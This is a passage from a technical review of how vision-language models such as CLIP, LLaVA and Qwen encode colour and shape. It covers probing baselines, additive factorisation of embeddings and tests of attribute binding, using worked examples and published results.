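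VLM-Lens uses an average over the whole input, but the wording of its questions is unlikely to give the answer away, since Johnson and colleagues' text-only network was close to chance on CLEVR's questions about attributes. The difficulty is that the probe has to predict the answers to questions, many of which take several steps. One example in Sheta and colleagues asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object. To answer, the model must find the brown object, determine its material, find the small cylinder of that material and identify its colour. If it does all this, the averaged activations may contain "green" as the answer. If it goes wrong at any step, they may not, even if the model encoded the colour of every object perfectly. A low score can therefore mean poor encoding of colour or poor reasoning.

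This matters most for LLaVA-1.5, and a second experiment by Sheta and colleagues suggests that colour encoding was not the main problem. They showed the model colour words such as "white" printed in yellow on a blue background, asked it to describe the colour in one word, and compared its activations with those for reference pictures of each colour. The activations were clearly more similar to the references for the matching colours than to the others, whether the match was with the background, the printed word or the colour of the letters. So the model does encode colour when it has no chain of steps to follow.

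Even LLaVA-1.5's small advantage over its control could arise without the model binding colours to objects. If the activations record which colours are in the scene but not which object has which, a probe could still answer with the colour of an object picked at random. It would be right about 42% of the time in a scene with three randomly coloured objects and about 21% of the time in a scene with ten, compared with the 12.5% expected from shuffled labels. Tests of binding therefore need stricter baselines. High scores like Qwen2-VL's are harder to explain this way. They suggest that the model had found the right object and worked out the answer, which is more than encoding an attribute.

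Sheta and colleagues' data could help separate encoding from reasoning, because some of their questions take only one step, such as asking for the shape of "the big brown shiny thing". If LLaVA-1.5 did well on those and poorly on longer chains, the problem would be its reasoning. A further control could account for what the wording gives away. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for language models that solve problems step by step, where a probe might succeed just by recognising how far along the chain a state is. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept that shortcut but removed any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5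 and a perfect probe scores 1. For CLEVR, the equivalent would be to ask the same question about many pictures and shuffle the answers only among those pictures. Any accuracy that remained after the shuffle would come from the wording, and the rest from the picture.

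## Are colour and shape stored as separate parts that add up?

A probe that names every object's colour correctly may be reading a pattern for red that all red objects share. It may also have learned separately that red cubes, red spheres and red cylinders are red. One way to find out is to check whether the embedding of a single object is close to a sum, with one vector for its colour, one for its shape and so on. This property is called additive factorisation. For an object with colour $c$ and shape $s$, it means

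$$z_{c,s} \approx m + u_c + v_s$$

where $m$ is the mean embedding of all the objects, $u_c$ is the same for every object of that colour, and $v_s$ is the same for every object of that shape. Further attributes add further terms.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) shows that if attribute $i$ has $n_i$ values, embeddings that are exact sums of attribute vectors span at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions. CLEVR has eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials, so its 96 kinds of object would span at most 12 dimensions. In an embedding space with at least 96 dimensions, 96 random vectors would span 96. Additivity is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

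Adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged, so the value vectors are not unique. Requiring each set of vectors to sum to zero removes the ambiguity. The vector for red then describes how red objects differ from the average object.

### Finding the parts by averaging

To estimate the vector for red, a researcher averages the embeddings of all red objects and subtracts the mean embedding of all objects. If every shape, size and material is equally common among the red objects, the vectors for those attributes cancel out in the average. Trager and colleagues prove that when the data include every combination of attributes, these averages give the closest additive approximation to the embeddings, measured by squared distance.

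The cancelling fails when combinations are missing. In Condition A of CLEVR's CoGenT test, purple occurs only on spheres and cylinders. Even if the embeddings were perfectly additive, the average purple object would be $m$ plus the purple vector plus half the sphere vector and half the cylinder vector. Because the three shape vectors sum to zero, the estimate for purple would include minus half the cube vector, which would distort predictions for purple cubes. Fitting all the value vectors jointly by least squares avoids this error.

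The usual measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert z_{c,s} - (m + u_c + v_s)\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z_{c,s} - m\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if every embedding is an exact sum and 0 if the value vectors explain nothing beyond the mean. But a code with no shared parts doesn't score 0. In a strictly conjunctive code, where each combination has its own coordinate, the average for red still contains a share of each red object's private pattern, and $R^2$ comes out as $\sum_i (n_i-1)/(\prod_i n_i - 1)$. That is 0.67 for two colours and two shapes, 0.39 for CLEVR's colours and shapes, and 0.12 for all four CLEVR attributes. A score of 0.5 can therefore be impressive on one dataset and worse than nothing on another.

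### Two colours and two shapes

With two values of each attribute, additivity comes down to one subtraction. If the code is additive, then

$$z_{\text{red cube}} - z_{\text{red sphere}} - z_{\text{blue cube}} + z_{\text{blue sphere}} = 0$$

because each of the four value vectors appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the mean appears twice with each sign. Geometrically, the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, so the step from blue to red is the same for cubes as for spheres. Here is an invented code that fails the test.

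| | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 | coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red sphere | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| blue cube | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| blue sphere | −2 | −2 | 1 |

The mean is zero, the vector for red is (2, 0, 0) and the vector for cube is (0, 2, 0). Their sum differs from the vector for the red cube by 1 in the third coordinate. The subtraction above gives (0, 0, 4), and the additive approximation's error for each object is a quarter of this in size. $R^2$ is 1 − 4/36, or about 0.89.

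Coordinate 1 gives the colour, coordinate 2 gives the shape, and coordinate 3 depends on the pairing. In general, a non-zero remainder means that the effect of changing the colour depends on the shape. But a remainder can also come from differences in lighting or position between the four pictures, so researchers should average over many pictures of each object. Scaling embeddings to unit length, as is usual with CLIP, can also create a remainder by distorting a parallelogram.

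### Pairs the probe has not met

A held-out combination is a pair of values, such as purple and cube, that never appear together in training, though each appears there in other pairs. Testing a probe on held-out combinations gives stronger evidence of reusable parts than testing it on new pictures of familiar pairs. With a strictly conjunctive code, which has a separate coordinate for each pair, a colour probe can be perfect on familiar pairs. But if the coordinate for purple cubes was always zero in training, the probe can only guess their colour.

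A colour probe trained on one shape can fail on another even when colour and shape are exactly additive. Suppose a red sphere is at (1, 0), a blue sphere is at (−1, 0), and changing a sphere into a cube adds (3, 1). A probe trained on the spheres will classify an object as red when its first coordinate is positive, so it will classify both the red cube at (4, 1) and the blue cube at (2, 1) as red. It gets the blue cube wrong because the change of shape moves objects along the direction the probe uses for colour. If the change added (0, 1) instead, which is at right angles to that direction, the probe would classify both cubes correctly. Transfer is therefore easiest when the parts add up and the directions for different attributes are orthogonal.

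Colour-shape pairs left out of the probe's training may not be new to a model like CLIP, whose own training data may have included thousands of purple cubes. Success on these pairs shows that CLIP's embeddings have a structure the probe can use, but not that CLIP could represent a purple cube correctly if it had been trained only on other purple things and other cubes.

### Captions first, then pictures

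Trager and colleagues looked for additive structure in CLIP's text embeddings. They used the labels of two photo collections, MIT-States (115 adjectives and 245 nouns) and UT-Zappos (16 materials and 12 types of shoe). They embedded a caption for every adjective–noun pair, averaged the embeddings to get one vector per word, and classified photographs with sums of these vectors. For MIT-States, this replaced 28,175 caption vectors with 360 word vectors. The sums did about as well as the full captions, but both had low accuracy. On MIT-States, the sums got both words right for 11.5% of photographs, compared with 7.7% for the full captions. On UT-Zappos, the sums got 10.8% right, compared with 12.4% for the full captions.

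As one would expect, captions containing idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" were measurably less additive. Given "a green house", an image generator drew something influenced by greenhouses, whereas the sum of the averaged vectors for "green" and "house" produced houses that were green.

Text embeddings are poor evidence of learned parts, however, because captions are already made of separate words. "A red car" and "a red house" share the word "red", and even a text encoder with random weights produced roughly additive embeddings for such captions. On MIT-States, the average error of the additive approximation was 0.04 for the random encoder and 0.23 for the trained one, and Trager and colleagues concluded that embeddings are already compositional before training. But the random encoder's embeddings were also much closer together. Divided by the average distance between embeddings,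 the error was 40% for the random encoder and 29% for the trained one. On UT-Zappos, it was 71% and 28%. By this measure, training made the embeddings more additive. Trager and colleagues' most convincing example uses the single words "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which have no words in common. The embeddings of these words were arranged regularly in the trained encoder but not in the random one.

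When the input is an image, colour and shape are less separate to begin with. If we ignore shading, subtracting the pixels of four pictures in the pattern above leaves the difference between red and blue wherever the outlines of the cube and the sphere differ, so the raw picture is closer to a product of colour and outline than to a sum.

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, looked for additive structure in CLIP's image embeddings. They first averaged the embeddings of several photographs of each combination, because every photograph also contains a background and other clutter. In a collection of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, the four combinations nearly formed a parallelogram when each was an average of 30 photographs.

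They also changed the kind of addition. Scaled to unit length, CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere is usually not on it. Berasi and colleagues map the points onto a flat space that touches the sphere at the mean $\mu$, average and add them there, and map the sum $v$ back with

$$\cos(\lVert v\rVert)\,\mu + \sin(\lVert v\rVert)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

They then classified photographs by comparing them with these sums, including sums for pairs missing from the training photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly when the candidates were the pairs that occur in the dataset.

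| | UT-Zappos, seen pairs | UT-Zappos, unseen pairs | MIT-States, seen pairs | MIT-States, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full captions | 11.9 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 45.3 |
| image vectors, ordinary sums | 5.6 | 32.1 | 15.0 | 20.9 |
| image vectors, sums on the sphere | 31.4 | 55.9 | 30.7 | 36.1 |

Each figure is a best case because the classifier was set to favour that column's pairs, seen or unseen, so the higher scores for unseen pairs don't mean that new pairs are easier. Image vectors built from other pairs did better than full captions on unseen shoes, and not much worse on the far more varied MIT-States.

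Berasi and colleagues conclude that image embeddings are not closely additive in the ordinary sense and that one must respect the curvature of the sphere. But curvature may not explain the whole gap between their method and ordinary addition. On UT-Zappos, the embeddings are on average only 28 degrees from the mean, and at that angle flattening the sphere changes distances by a few per cent. Their method also returns every sum to unit length, while ordinary sums, as they define them, keep their different lengths, and a dot product favours longer vectors. Rescaling the ordinary sums to unit length would show how much of the gap is due to curvature.

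Value vectors averaged from photographs also pick up whatever tends to appear with the value. When Berasi and colleagues fed their sums to an image generator, the images for "boat" also contained water, those for "inflated" contained round objects, and "tiger" plus "horse" gave something like a zebra. CLEVR prevents most of this by pairing attributes at random, which is a good reason to test additivity on rendered objects even if people care more about photographs.

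### More pictures or more pairs

Whether additive structure arises seems to depend on the training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers from scratch to control which combinations of attribute values each network was trained on. They chose two attributes with $n$ values each, trained on $k$ combinations for every value, and tested on the rest. With four values per attribute and two combinations per value, the network trains on eight of the 16 combinations. Position, rotation or background could vary freely, so the number of images could grow while the combinations stayed the same.

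Training on more values and more combinations improved accuracy on new pairs, but training on more pictures of the same pairs did not. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With moderate variety, they learned features that distinguished the values but did not add up. The embeddings became additive only with high variety. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test pairs, which makes the results optimistic and the failures stronger evidence. Even web-scale data may lack the necessary variety, as most combinations of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

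Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the embeddings are additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation to all the others. The parallelogram shows why so few can be enough. In CoGenT's Condition A, every colour occurs on spheres and on one other shape. If embeddings are additive, the embedding of a purple cube equals that of a purple sphere plus that of a blue cube minus that of a blue sphere, and all three of those objects occur in training. This method requires the training combinations to be connected through shared colours and shapes. If red and blue occurred only on cubes and spheres, and green and yellow only on cylinders and cones, the embedding of a red cone could not be calculated from the known ones.

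### What perfect generalisation would require

That theorem derives generalisation from additivity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue in the opposite direction. They take a frozen encoder, train linear probes for each attribute on some of the combinations, and set three requirements.

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, there is some point in the embedding space that the probes would classify as that combination.
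- **Transferability:** whichever permitted set of combinations the probes were trained on, they classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to the same picture.

Transferability implies divisibility, but the researchers list divisibility separately because it shows the minimum number of dimensions an embedding needs. Linear probes can tell apart all combinations of $k$ attributes only if the embedding has at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each attribute has.

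The main theorem applies to attributes with two values each, such as red or blue and cube or sphere, and to probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The permitted training sets are either all sets with one more than half the combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in one attribute. If all three requirements hold, the embeddings must be exact sums, and the directions for different attributes must be orthogonal.

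With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four objects as a training set. When a linear boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns the probe towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Scale the colour probe's score so that the nearest training objects on either side of this boundary score +1 for red and −1 for blue. If a training set has only one red object, that object scores +1 because no other red object can be nearer. Each red object is the only red one in some training set, and stability keeps the scores the same across training sets, so the red cube and the red sphere both score +1. By the same reasoning, both blue objects score −1. Changing the shape therefore does not change the colour score, so the shape difference is orthogonal to the colour probe's direction.

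The widest gap also runs along the shortest line between two segments, one joining the red objects and the other joining the blue ones. Because of stability, this shortest step has the same length and direction for every training set. When a training set has only one blue object, the step leads from that object to the red segment. When it has only one red object, the reverse step leads from that object to the blue segment. The two segments must therefore be parallel and equally long, and the step leads from each end of the blue segment to an end of the red one. It leads from the blue cube to the red cube, because if it led to the red sphere, the shape probe could not give both cubes one score and both spheres another. The four embeddings thus form a rectangle. Its opposite sides are equal, which is additivity, and its corners are right angles, which is orthogonality. Uselis and colleagues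 also show the converse, that additive and orthogonal embeddings are sufficient for all three requirements in the same setting.

The invented code with three coordinates shows that the need for exact sums comes mostly from stability, the requirement that confidence stay the same. A colour probe trained on all the code's objects except the blue sphere still puts the blue sphere on the blue side of the widest-gap boundary, but with a score of −1/3 instead of −1. By symmetry, the same happens for either attribute and whichever object is missing. The code therefore gets the colour and shape of every missing object right although it is not additive, and it fails only the stability requirement. So the "requires" in the title is true of an unusually strict kind of generalisation, since naming the right colour and shape for every new pair does not by itself require exact sums.

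### How additive real models are

The same researchers measured additivity in several versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different training loss) and DINO. They used three sets of rendered images: dSprites (simple flat shapes), MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) and PUG-Animal (animals in realistic settings). Before calculating $R^2$, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the attributes use, and rescaled them so that a few large directions could not dominate.

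Both steps change the score. In the three-coordinate code, rescaling alone lowers $R^2$ from 0.89 to 0.67, because coordinate 3 then counts as much as the others. Keeping only the probes' directions raises it to 1, because probes trained on all four objects give coordinate 3 no weight. The published scores therefore measure how additive the linearly readable part of an embedding is, and may leave out the information that depends on pairings.

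Even so, the trained models scored only about 0.4 to 0.6. A randomly initialised network scored 0.12 to 0.42, and every trained model beat it on every dataset. Training had a clearer effect on orthogonality. The average cosine similarity between directions for different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in the random one. DINO, which learned without captions, showed the same pattern, so language is not necessary for it.

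Models with a higher $R^2$ also did better on held-out combinations when the probes had trained on 10% of all combinations. The random network was worst on both measures. This supports the idea that additivity helps, but the two measures are not independent, since the same trained probes determine both the accuracy and the directions used for $R^2$. A model with generally better features could also score well on both without one causing the other. The evidence is stronger because the relation held when the researchers varied the share of training combinations from 0.1% to over 99%, and when they used CLIP-style text embeddings instead of trained probes.

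The theorem gives these findings limited support. It is more a reason to measure additivity and orthogonality than to expect them, because it concerns models that generalise perfectly and stably, and none of the tested models do. Showing that a model which generalises fairly well must be fairly additive would take a separate proof with error bounds. The theorem also covers only attributes with two values; for attributes with more, the researchers tested what they call the natural extension. It assumes that the encoder is fixed while the probes are retrained on different data, whereas a model like CLIP learns its encoder once, from one dataset. Uselis and colleagues suggest that current models are converging on the ideal geometry, but a similar, moderate $R^2$ across model families is not evidence of movement in any direction.

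### Two other ways to measure shared parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general measure called tree reconstruction error. The researcher describes each input as a tree of parts, chooses a rule for combining the parts' vectors, and searches for the vectors that best reproduce the model's embeddings. The error is the distance between the reconstruction and the real embedding. If the rule is addition, the distance is squared and every combination is present, the best vectors are the averages described above, and the total error is the numerator in the formula for $R^2$. Trees are useful when the order of combination matters, as in "a red cube on a blue sphere". In general, the researcher has to find the vectors by optimisation, which Trager and colleagues mention as a drawback. The choice of rule also matters, because a flexible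 enough rule could reconstruct almost any embedding from almost any parts.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, doesn't require value vectors. The researcher calculates the similarity between the embeddings of each pair of objects, arranges the results in a matrix, and correlates that matrix with the one a hypothesis predicts. Because the method compares only similarities, researchers can also use it to compare a network with a brain, or networks of different sizes.

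Haputhanthri and colleagues found correlations for Qwen2.5-VL of 0.93 with a compositional pattern and 0.63 with a conjunctive one. They placed each of the 16 combinations of four colours and four letter shapes at 81 positions, averaged the embeddings of the patch containing the object, and then averaged the similarity matrices over layers.

An additive code also correlates with the conjunctive pattern. Suppose the compositional matrix has a 1 for identical combinations, 0.5 for those that share one value and 0 for the rest, while the conjunctive matrix has a 1 for identical combinations and 0 everywhere else. Over all 256 entries for the 16 combinations, the two matrices correlate at 0.63. A perfectly additive code would therefore correlate at 0.63 with the conjunctive matrix, so a correlation of that size is not evidence that a code is partly conjunctive. LLaVA-1.5 correlated at 0.83 with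 the compositional pattern and 0.56 with the conjunctive one. Gemma-3 correlated at 0.62 and 0.46, so it fits neither pattern well.

The analysis is also less specific than the parallelogram test. A product code multiplies its colour and shape parts instead of adding them. If different colours have a similarity of 0.5 in such a code, and different shapes do too, then objects that share one value have a similarity of 0.5 and objects that share neither have a similarity of 0.25. The resulting similarity matrix still correlates at 0.97 with the compositional one. The 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL is therefore good evidence that objects with a value in common have overlapping embeddings, but it does not establish that the embeddings are sums.

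### What shared parts cost

Overlap makes it harder for a model to find one object among many. If a model searches for a green T by comparing each object with the target, a green L and a red T each match halfway. Suppose the target gets an attention score of 2, each half-match gets 1 and everything else gets 0, and the display contains one target, 33 half-matches and 16 other objects. Attention weights are proportional to $e$ raised to the score, so the half-matches together receive 79% of the attention and the target receives 6.5%.

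Haputhanthri and colleagues used displays with this composition when they found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention was drawn to half-matches. The finding fits their view that overlap causes the model's binding errors, but they did not test whether reducing the overlap reduced the errors. Attending to half-matches is also a sensible first step in any search, as long as a later step rejects them.

They had more direct evidence that looking at objects one at a time helps. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately and another to point first, by writing down each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Training displays contained at most one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new displays with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more, even though extra targets should make the task easier. Pointing also shifted attention from the distractors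 to the target.

After training on a counting task with up to 10 objects, the version that answered immediately fell to 0% on displays with 11 to 15. That may have little to do with binding, since it had never been trained to give those answers, whereas the pointing version could count its own list. A more useful comparison replaced the coordinates with dots and left the rest of the written answer unchanged. This made performance worse, so the benefit did not come just from writing more before answering. Coordinates helped most when they came immediately before the object's description.

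Haputhanthri and colleagues used Molmo, a model already trained to point, to test whether attention guides the pointing. They replaced its attention pattern for one object with its pattern for another, which made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in a small group of attention components in layer 19. When they disabled similar components in Qwen2.5-VL, its performance dropped substantially.

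Haputhanthri and colleagues connect these results with a theory from cognitive science, in which shared representations let people generalise flexibly but limit how many things they can process at once. The two-by-two subtraction gives an exact version of this trade-off for a model that represents a scene by adding up its objects' embeddings. The sum for a red cube and a blue sphere, minus the sum for a blue cube and a red sphere, equals the remainder. In the three-coordinate code, the two scenes add up to (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), so they differ only in the non-additive coordinate. If the code for single objects were perfectly additive, which is the best case for recognising a purple cube for the first time, the two scenes would have identical embeddings.

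## Does a single embedding record which colour belongs to which shape?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether CLIP's embeddings record which colour belongs to which shape, largely because they ran different tests. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of binding. A model has cross-modal binding if its cosine similarities between pictures and captions rank every attribute value and every object in a scene above every absent one. It has uni-modal binding if a trained probe can recover the objects from image embeddings or text embeddings alone. CLIP fails the cross-modal test but does well on the uni-modal one.

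### From one object to two

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) argues that CLIP is poor at binding concepts, based on tests with three sets of CLEVR-style pictures. Each picture in the first set showed one object, and CLIP had to choose the right label, such as "red cube", from five colour–shape combinations. Each picture in the second set showed two objects that differed in both colour and shape, but the correct label named only one of them. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "yellow cube", "red sphere" and two random combinations. The third set tested spatial relations. A label such as "cube left of cylinder" competed with labels that swapped the two shapes, reversed the relation or replaced one of the shapes.

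CLIP chose the correct label for 92.4% of the single objects in the set's held-out combinations. With two objects, it scored 31.4% on the same combinations, where guessing among five labels would give 20%. On the relations, it scored between 0% and 27%, and every wrong label it chose had the right two shapes in the wrong arrangement. BLIP, a similar model, showed the same drop from one object to two.

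Lewis and colleagues also tried to fix how the text is encoded. They kept CLIP's image embeddings frozen and trained new word vectors, which they combined into label vectors using different fixed rules. One rule, circular convolution, is a compressed form of the tensor product. The role–filler rule binds each word to a vector for its grammatical role (adjective or noun) and adds the results. For comparison, they fine-tuned all of CLIP and, separately, only its input vectors for the colour and shape words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

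| label vectors | one object, new pairs | two objects, training pairs | two objects, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5 | 86.9 | 0.3 |
| CLIP, new input vectors | 88.7 | 37.6 | 11.2 |
| sum of word vectors | 85.2 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| role–filler sum | 80.6 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| coordinate-by-coordinate product | 5.4 | 86.7 | 0.1 |
| circular convolution | 4.1 | 46.3 | 0.3 |
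| adjective matrix times noun vector | 0.9 | 99.4 | 0.1 |

The two sums do well on single objects and cannot even fit the training pictures with two. Simple algebra explains why. If labels are sums of word vectors, then

$$t_{\text{red cube}} + t_{\text{yellow sphere}} = t_{\text{yellow cube}} + t_{\text{red sphere}}$$

If we ignore differences in length, any image embedding therefore has the same total similarity to the two true labels as to the two false ones. The model cannot rank both true labels above both false ones, however much the embedding records about the scene. At best, it will name one of the two objects correctly. If the colour and the shape with the higher similarities belong to different objects, it will get both wrong. When the model's colour and shape preferences are independent, the expected score is 25%. The role–filler rule has the same limit, because binding "red" to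 "adjective" only produces another vector for red, without binding red to cube.

Unchanged CLIP behaves much like this. Its captions for single objects are roughly additive, as Trager and colleagues found, and its scores with two objects are close to 25% on both large sets of pairs. On a small validation set with two labels, brown cube and green cylinder, it scored 7.2%. Guessing would not easily explain such a low score, but a consistent preference for the colour of one object and the shape of the other would. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, repeated the test with cones added. On one set, CLIP usually chose a colour and a shape that were in the picture but paired them wrongly. It chose the right label 22% of the time, one of the two swapped labels 73% and a random label 5%.

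Lewis and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that CLIP's image embeddings behave like a bag of concepts, because additive labels would produce the same failure even if the image embeddings were perfect.

The models that multiply have no such limit, and some of them fit the training pairs well. They scored nearly 0% on new pairs, far below guessing, which suggests that they learned to reject those labels. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the overfitting was worse because the new pairs had appeared in training only as wrong answers. When they fine-tuned CLIP on correct labels alone, it scored 76% on new pictures of the training pairs and 23% on new pairs. ViLT, a model that processes picture and text together in one transformer, reached 83% on new pairs after fine-tuning.

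A model can also get high training scores without binding colour to shape. Lewis and colleagues divided the cubes and cylinders between training and test as CoGenT does, so the training cubes came in three colours and the cylinders in three others. If red cubes never occur, the cube in a scene that contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere must be blue. This kind of elimination determines the pairing in 39 of the 51 possible training scenes. A bag-of-concepts model that used it, and guessed among the three plausible labels in the other 12 scenes, would score 84%, about as much as fine-tuned CLIP. The 99.4% for adjective matrices is harder to explain without binding, and it was an early sign that CLIP's image embeddings record pairings.

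### One probe per shape

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* that labels for single objects are an unfair test. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" mentions something about both objects, whereas the correct label "yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. A model trained to match pictures with complete captions could reasonably score the wrong label higher. They therefore gave CLIP a choice between two full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". CLIP still did little better than guessing.

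They then trained two separate linear probes for each shape, one on image embeddings and one on text embeddings. Each cube probe, for example, was trained to predict the colour of the cube in any two-object scene that contained one. They used 5,000 new CLEVR pictures and two sets of photorealistic scenes with two animals each, PUG:SPAR and their own PUG:SPARE. All the results in the table are for scenes the probes had not been trained on.

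| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe on image embeddings | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| probe on text embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| chance, as published | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| chance for a bag of concepts | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CLIP's choice between full captions | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Image probes on two smaller versions of CLIP scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain the pairings, and that the failure comes from how CLIP compares the two embeddings.

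### What guessing would score

The published chance level of 0.12 is one divided by the number of colours. But a bag of concepts narrows the answer to the two colours present, so a guess is right half the time. In the CLEVR pictures, the two objects also have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and then there is nothing to guess. The correct chance level is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5625$$

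In PUG:SPARE the colours always differ, so it is 0.5.

With a pure bag of concepts, the real score might be even lower, because Koishigarina and colleagues held out combinations of two objects. If the scene with a red cube and a blue sphere is in the test set, the scene with a blue cube and a red sphere is probably in the training set. A bag of concepts gives both scenes the same embedding, so a probe that learned to answer "blue" for the cube in the training scene would wrongly give the same answer for the test scene.

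Most of the result remains after the correction. On a scale where 0 is the corrected chance level and 1 is a perfect score, the image probes score 0.91 on CLEVR and 0.90 on PUG:SPARE, so CLIP's image embeddings are clearly not a pure bag of concepts.

But the test does not show that the probes can read new pairings of colour and shape, because brown cubes and red cylinders both occur in the training scenes, even if never in the same one. A conjunctive code, which represents each of the 24 colour–shape pairs separately and is summed over the objects in a scene, would pass the test perfectly.

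### A control that kept the pairings

Koishigarina and colleagues ran a control meant to show how a real bag of concepts would score. They trained CLIP's architecture from random weights to report which colours were in a CLEVR scene, without linking them to shapes. Probes on its embeddings scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, which they took as confirmation that a bag of concepts lacks the structure needed to link colours to shapes.

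Compared with 0.56, both figures mean that the control embeddings still contained pairings, although they look like partial failures compared with a chance level of 0.12. On the corrected scale, the image control scores 0.22 and the text control 0.66. This isn't surprising, since rewarding a network for naming colours doesn't reward it for discarding other information. The control was therefore not a bag of concepts. A sum of separate vectors for the colours and shapes in each scene would have been a better control.

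The text control also weakens the evidence from text probes. The captions all follow one template, with each colour word directly before its shape, so an encoder that keeps some word order can preserve the pairing without having learned anything about colours and shapes. A perfect score on these captions is therefore little evidence of how well probes would do on richer ones. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) trained probes to reconstruct whole captions from their embeddings, and found that CLIP's text encoder fell short on captions that attach attributes to objects.

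For images, the gap between 0.66 and 0.96 is more informative, but the control network had different training data and a different task. A network with random weights would be a simpler comparison, though probes on such a network can also score high. Uselis and colleagues report 0.90 for object probes on an untrained image encoder with PUG:SPARE.

### When position gives the colour away

In PUG:SPAR, either the left animal is blue and the right one is red, or the left animal is covered in grass and the right one in stone. A probe can therefore predict the elephant's colour from which of these two settings the picture uses and which side the elephant is on. The probe's score of 0.99 shows that the embedding ties animals to positions, which is a form of binding, but it doesn't show that the embedding ties animals to colours.

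Koishigarina and colleagues noticed this shortcut and made PUG:SPARE to remove it. Any of eight colours can appear on either side, and the background and the animal in front also vary. The image probes still scored 0.95, so the shortcut did not explain most of the result.

Another advantage of a linear probe is that it cannot reliably match colours to shapes using only separate facts about their positions. Suppose an embedding added up facts such as "red on the left", "blue on the right", "cube on the left" and "sphere on the right". These facts determine the cube's colour, but a probe has to combine them, using the left-hand colour if the cube is on the left and the right-hand colour otherwise. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot do this for every arrangement. When colours and positions vary independently, it therefore succeeds only if the encoder has already done some of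 the combining.

### More objects

As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes rose to ten, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on text embeddings but fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on image embeddings. The scoring may explain part of this fall, because larger scenes can contain several cubes and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the colours of all of them. This makes accuracies hard to compare across scenes of different sizes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* avoids the problem by measuring binding in bits.

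Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a search task like Treisman and Gelade's. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect the red sphere. Accuracy was above 0.8 with up to 35 objects, both for CLEVR solids and for coloured letters. A CLIP network with random weights performed at chance, as did the trained CLIP when choosing between captions.

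The researchers argue that a bag of concepts could not do this, because the red sphere adds no new colour or shape. That holds if the bag records only which values are present. If it also records how many objects have each value, a simple subtraction is enough:

| | red objects | cubes | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 green spheres, 14 red cubes | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| the same, plus one red sphere | 15 | 14 | 1 |

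A linear classifier can compute this difference without any information about pairings. It would need quite precise counts, so binding may still be the better explanation. A stricter task would compare pictures with an added red sphere and green cube to pictures with an added green sphere and red cube. The counts would then be identical, and only the pairings would differ.

### The same information in different directions

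An image encoder and a text encoder can both record which colour belongs to which shape and still fail to match on that pairing. In this invented example, the first coordinate stands for the contents of the scene, the second for the pairing in pictures and the third for the pairing in captions.

| | contents | pairing, pictures | pairing, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture: red cube, blue sphere | 2 | 1 | 0 |
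| picture: blue cube, red sphere | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| caption: "red cube and blue sphere" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| caption: "blue cube and red sphere" | 2 | 0 | −1 |

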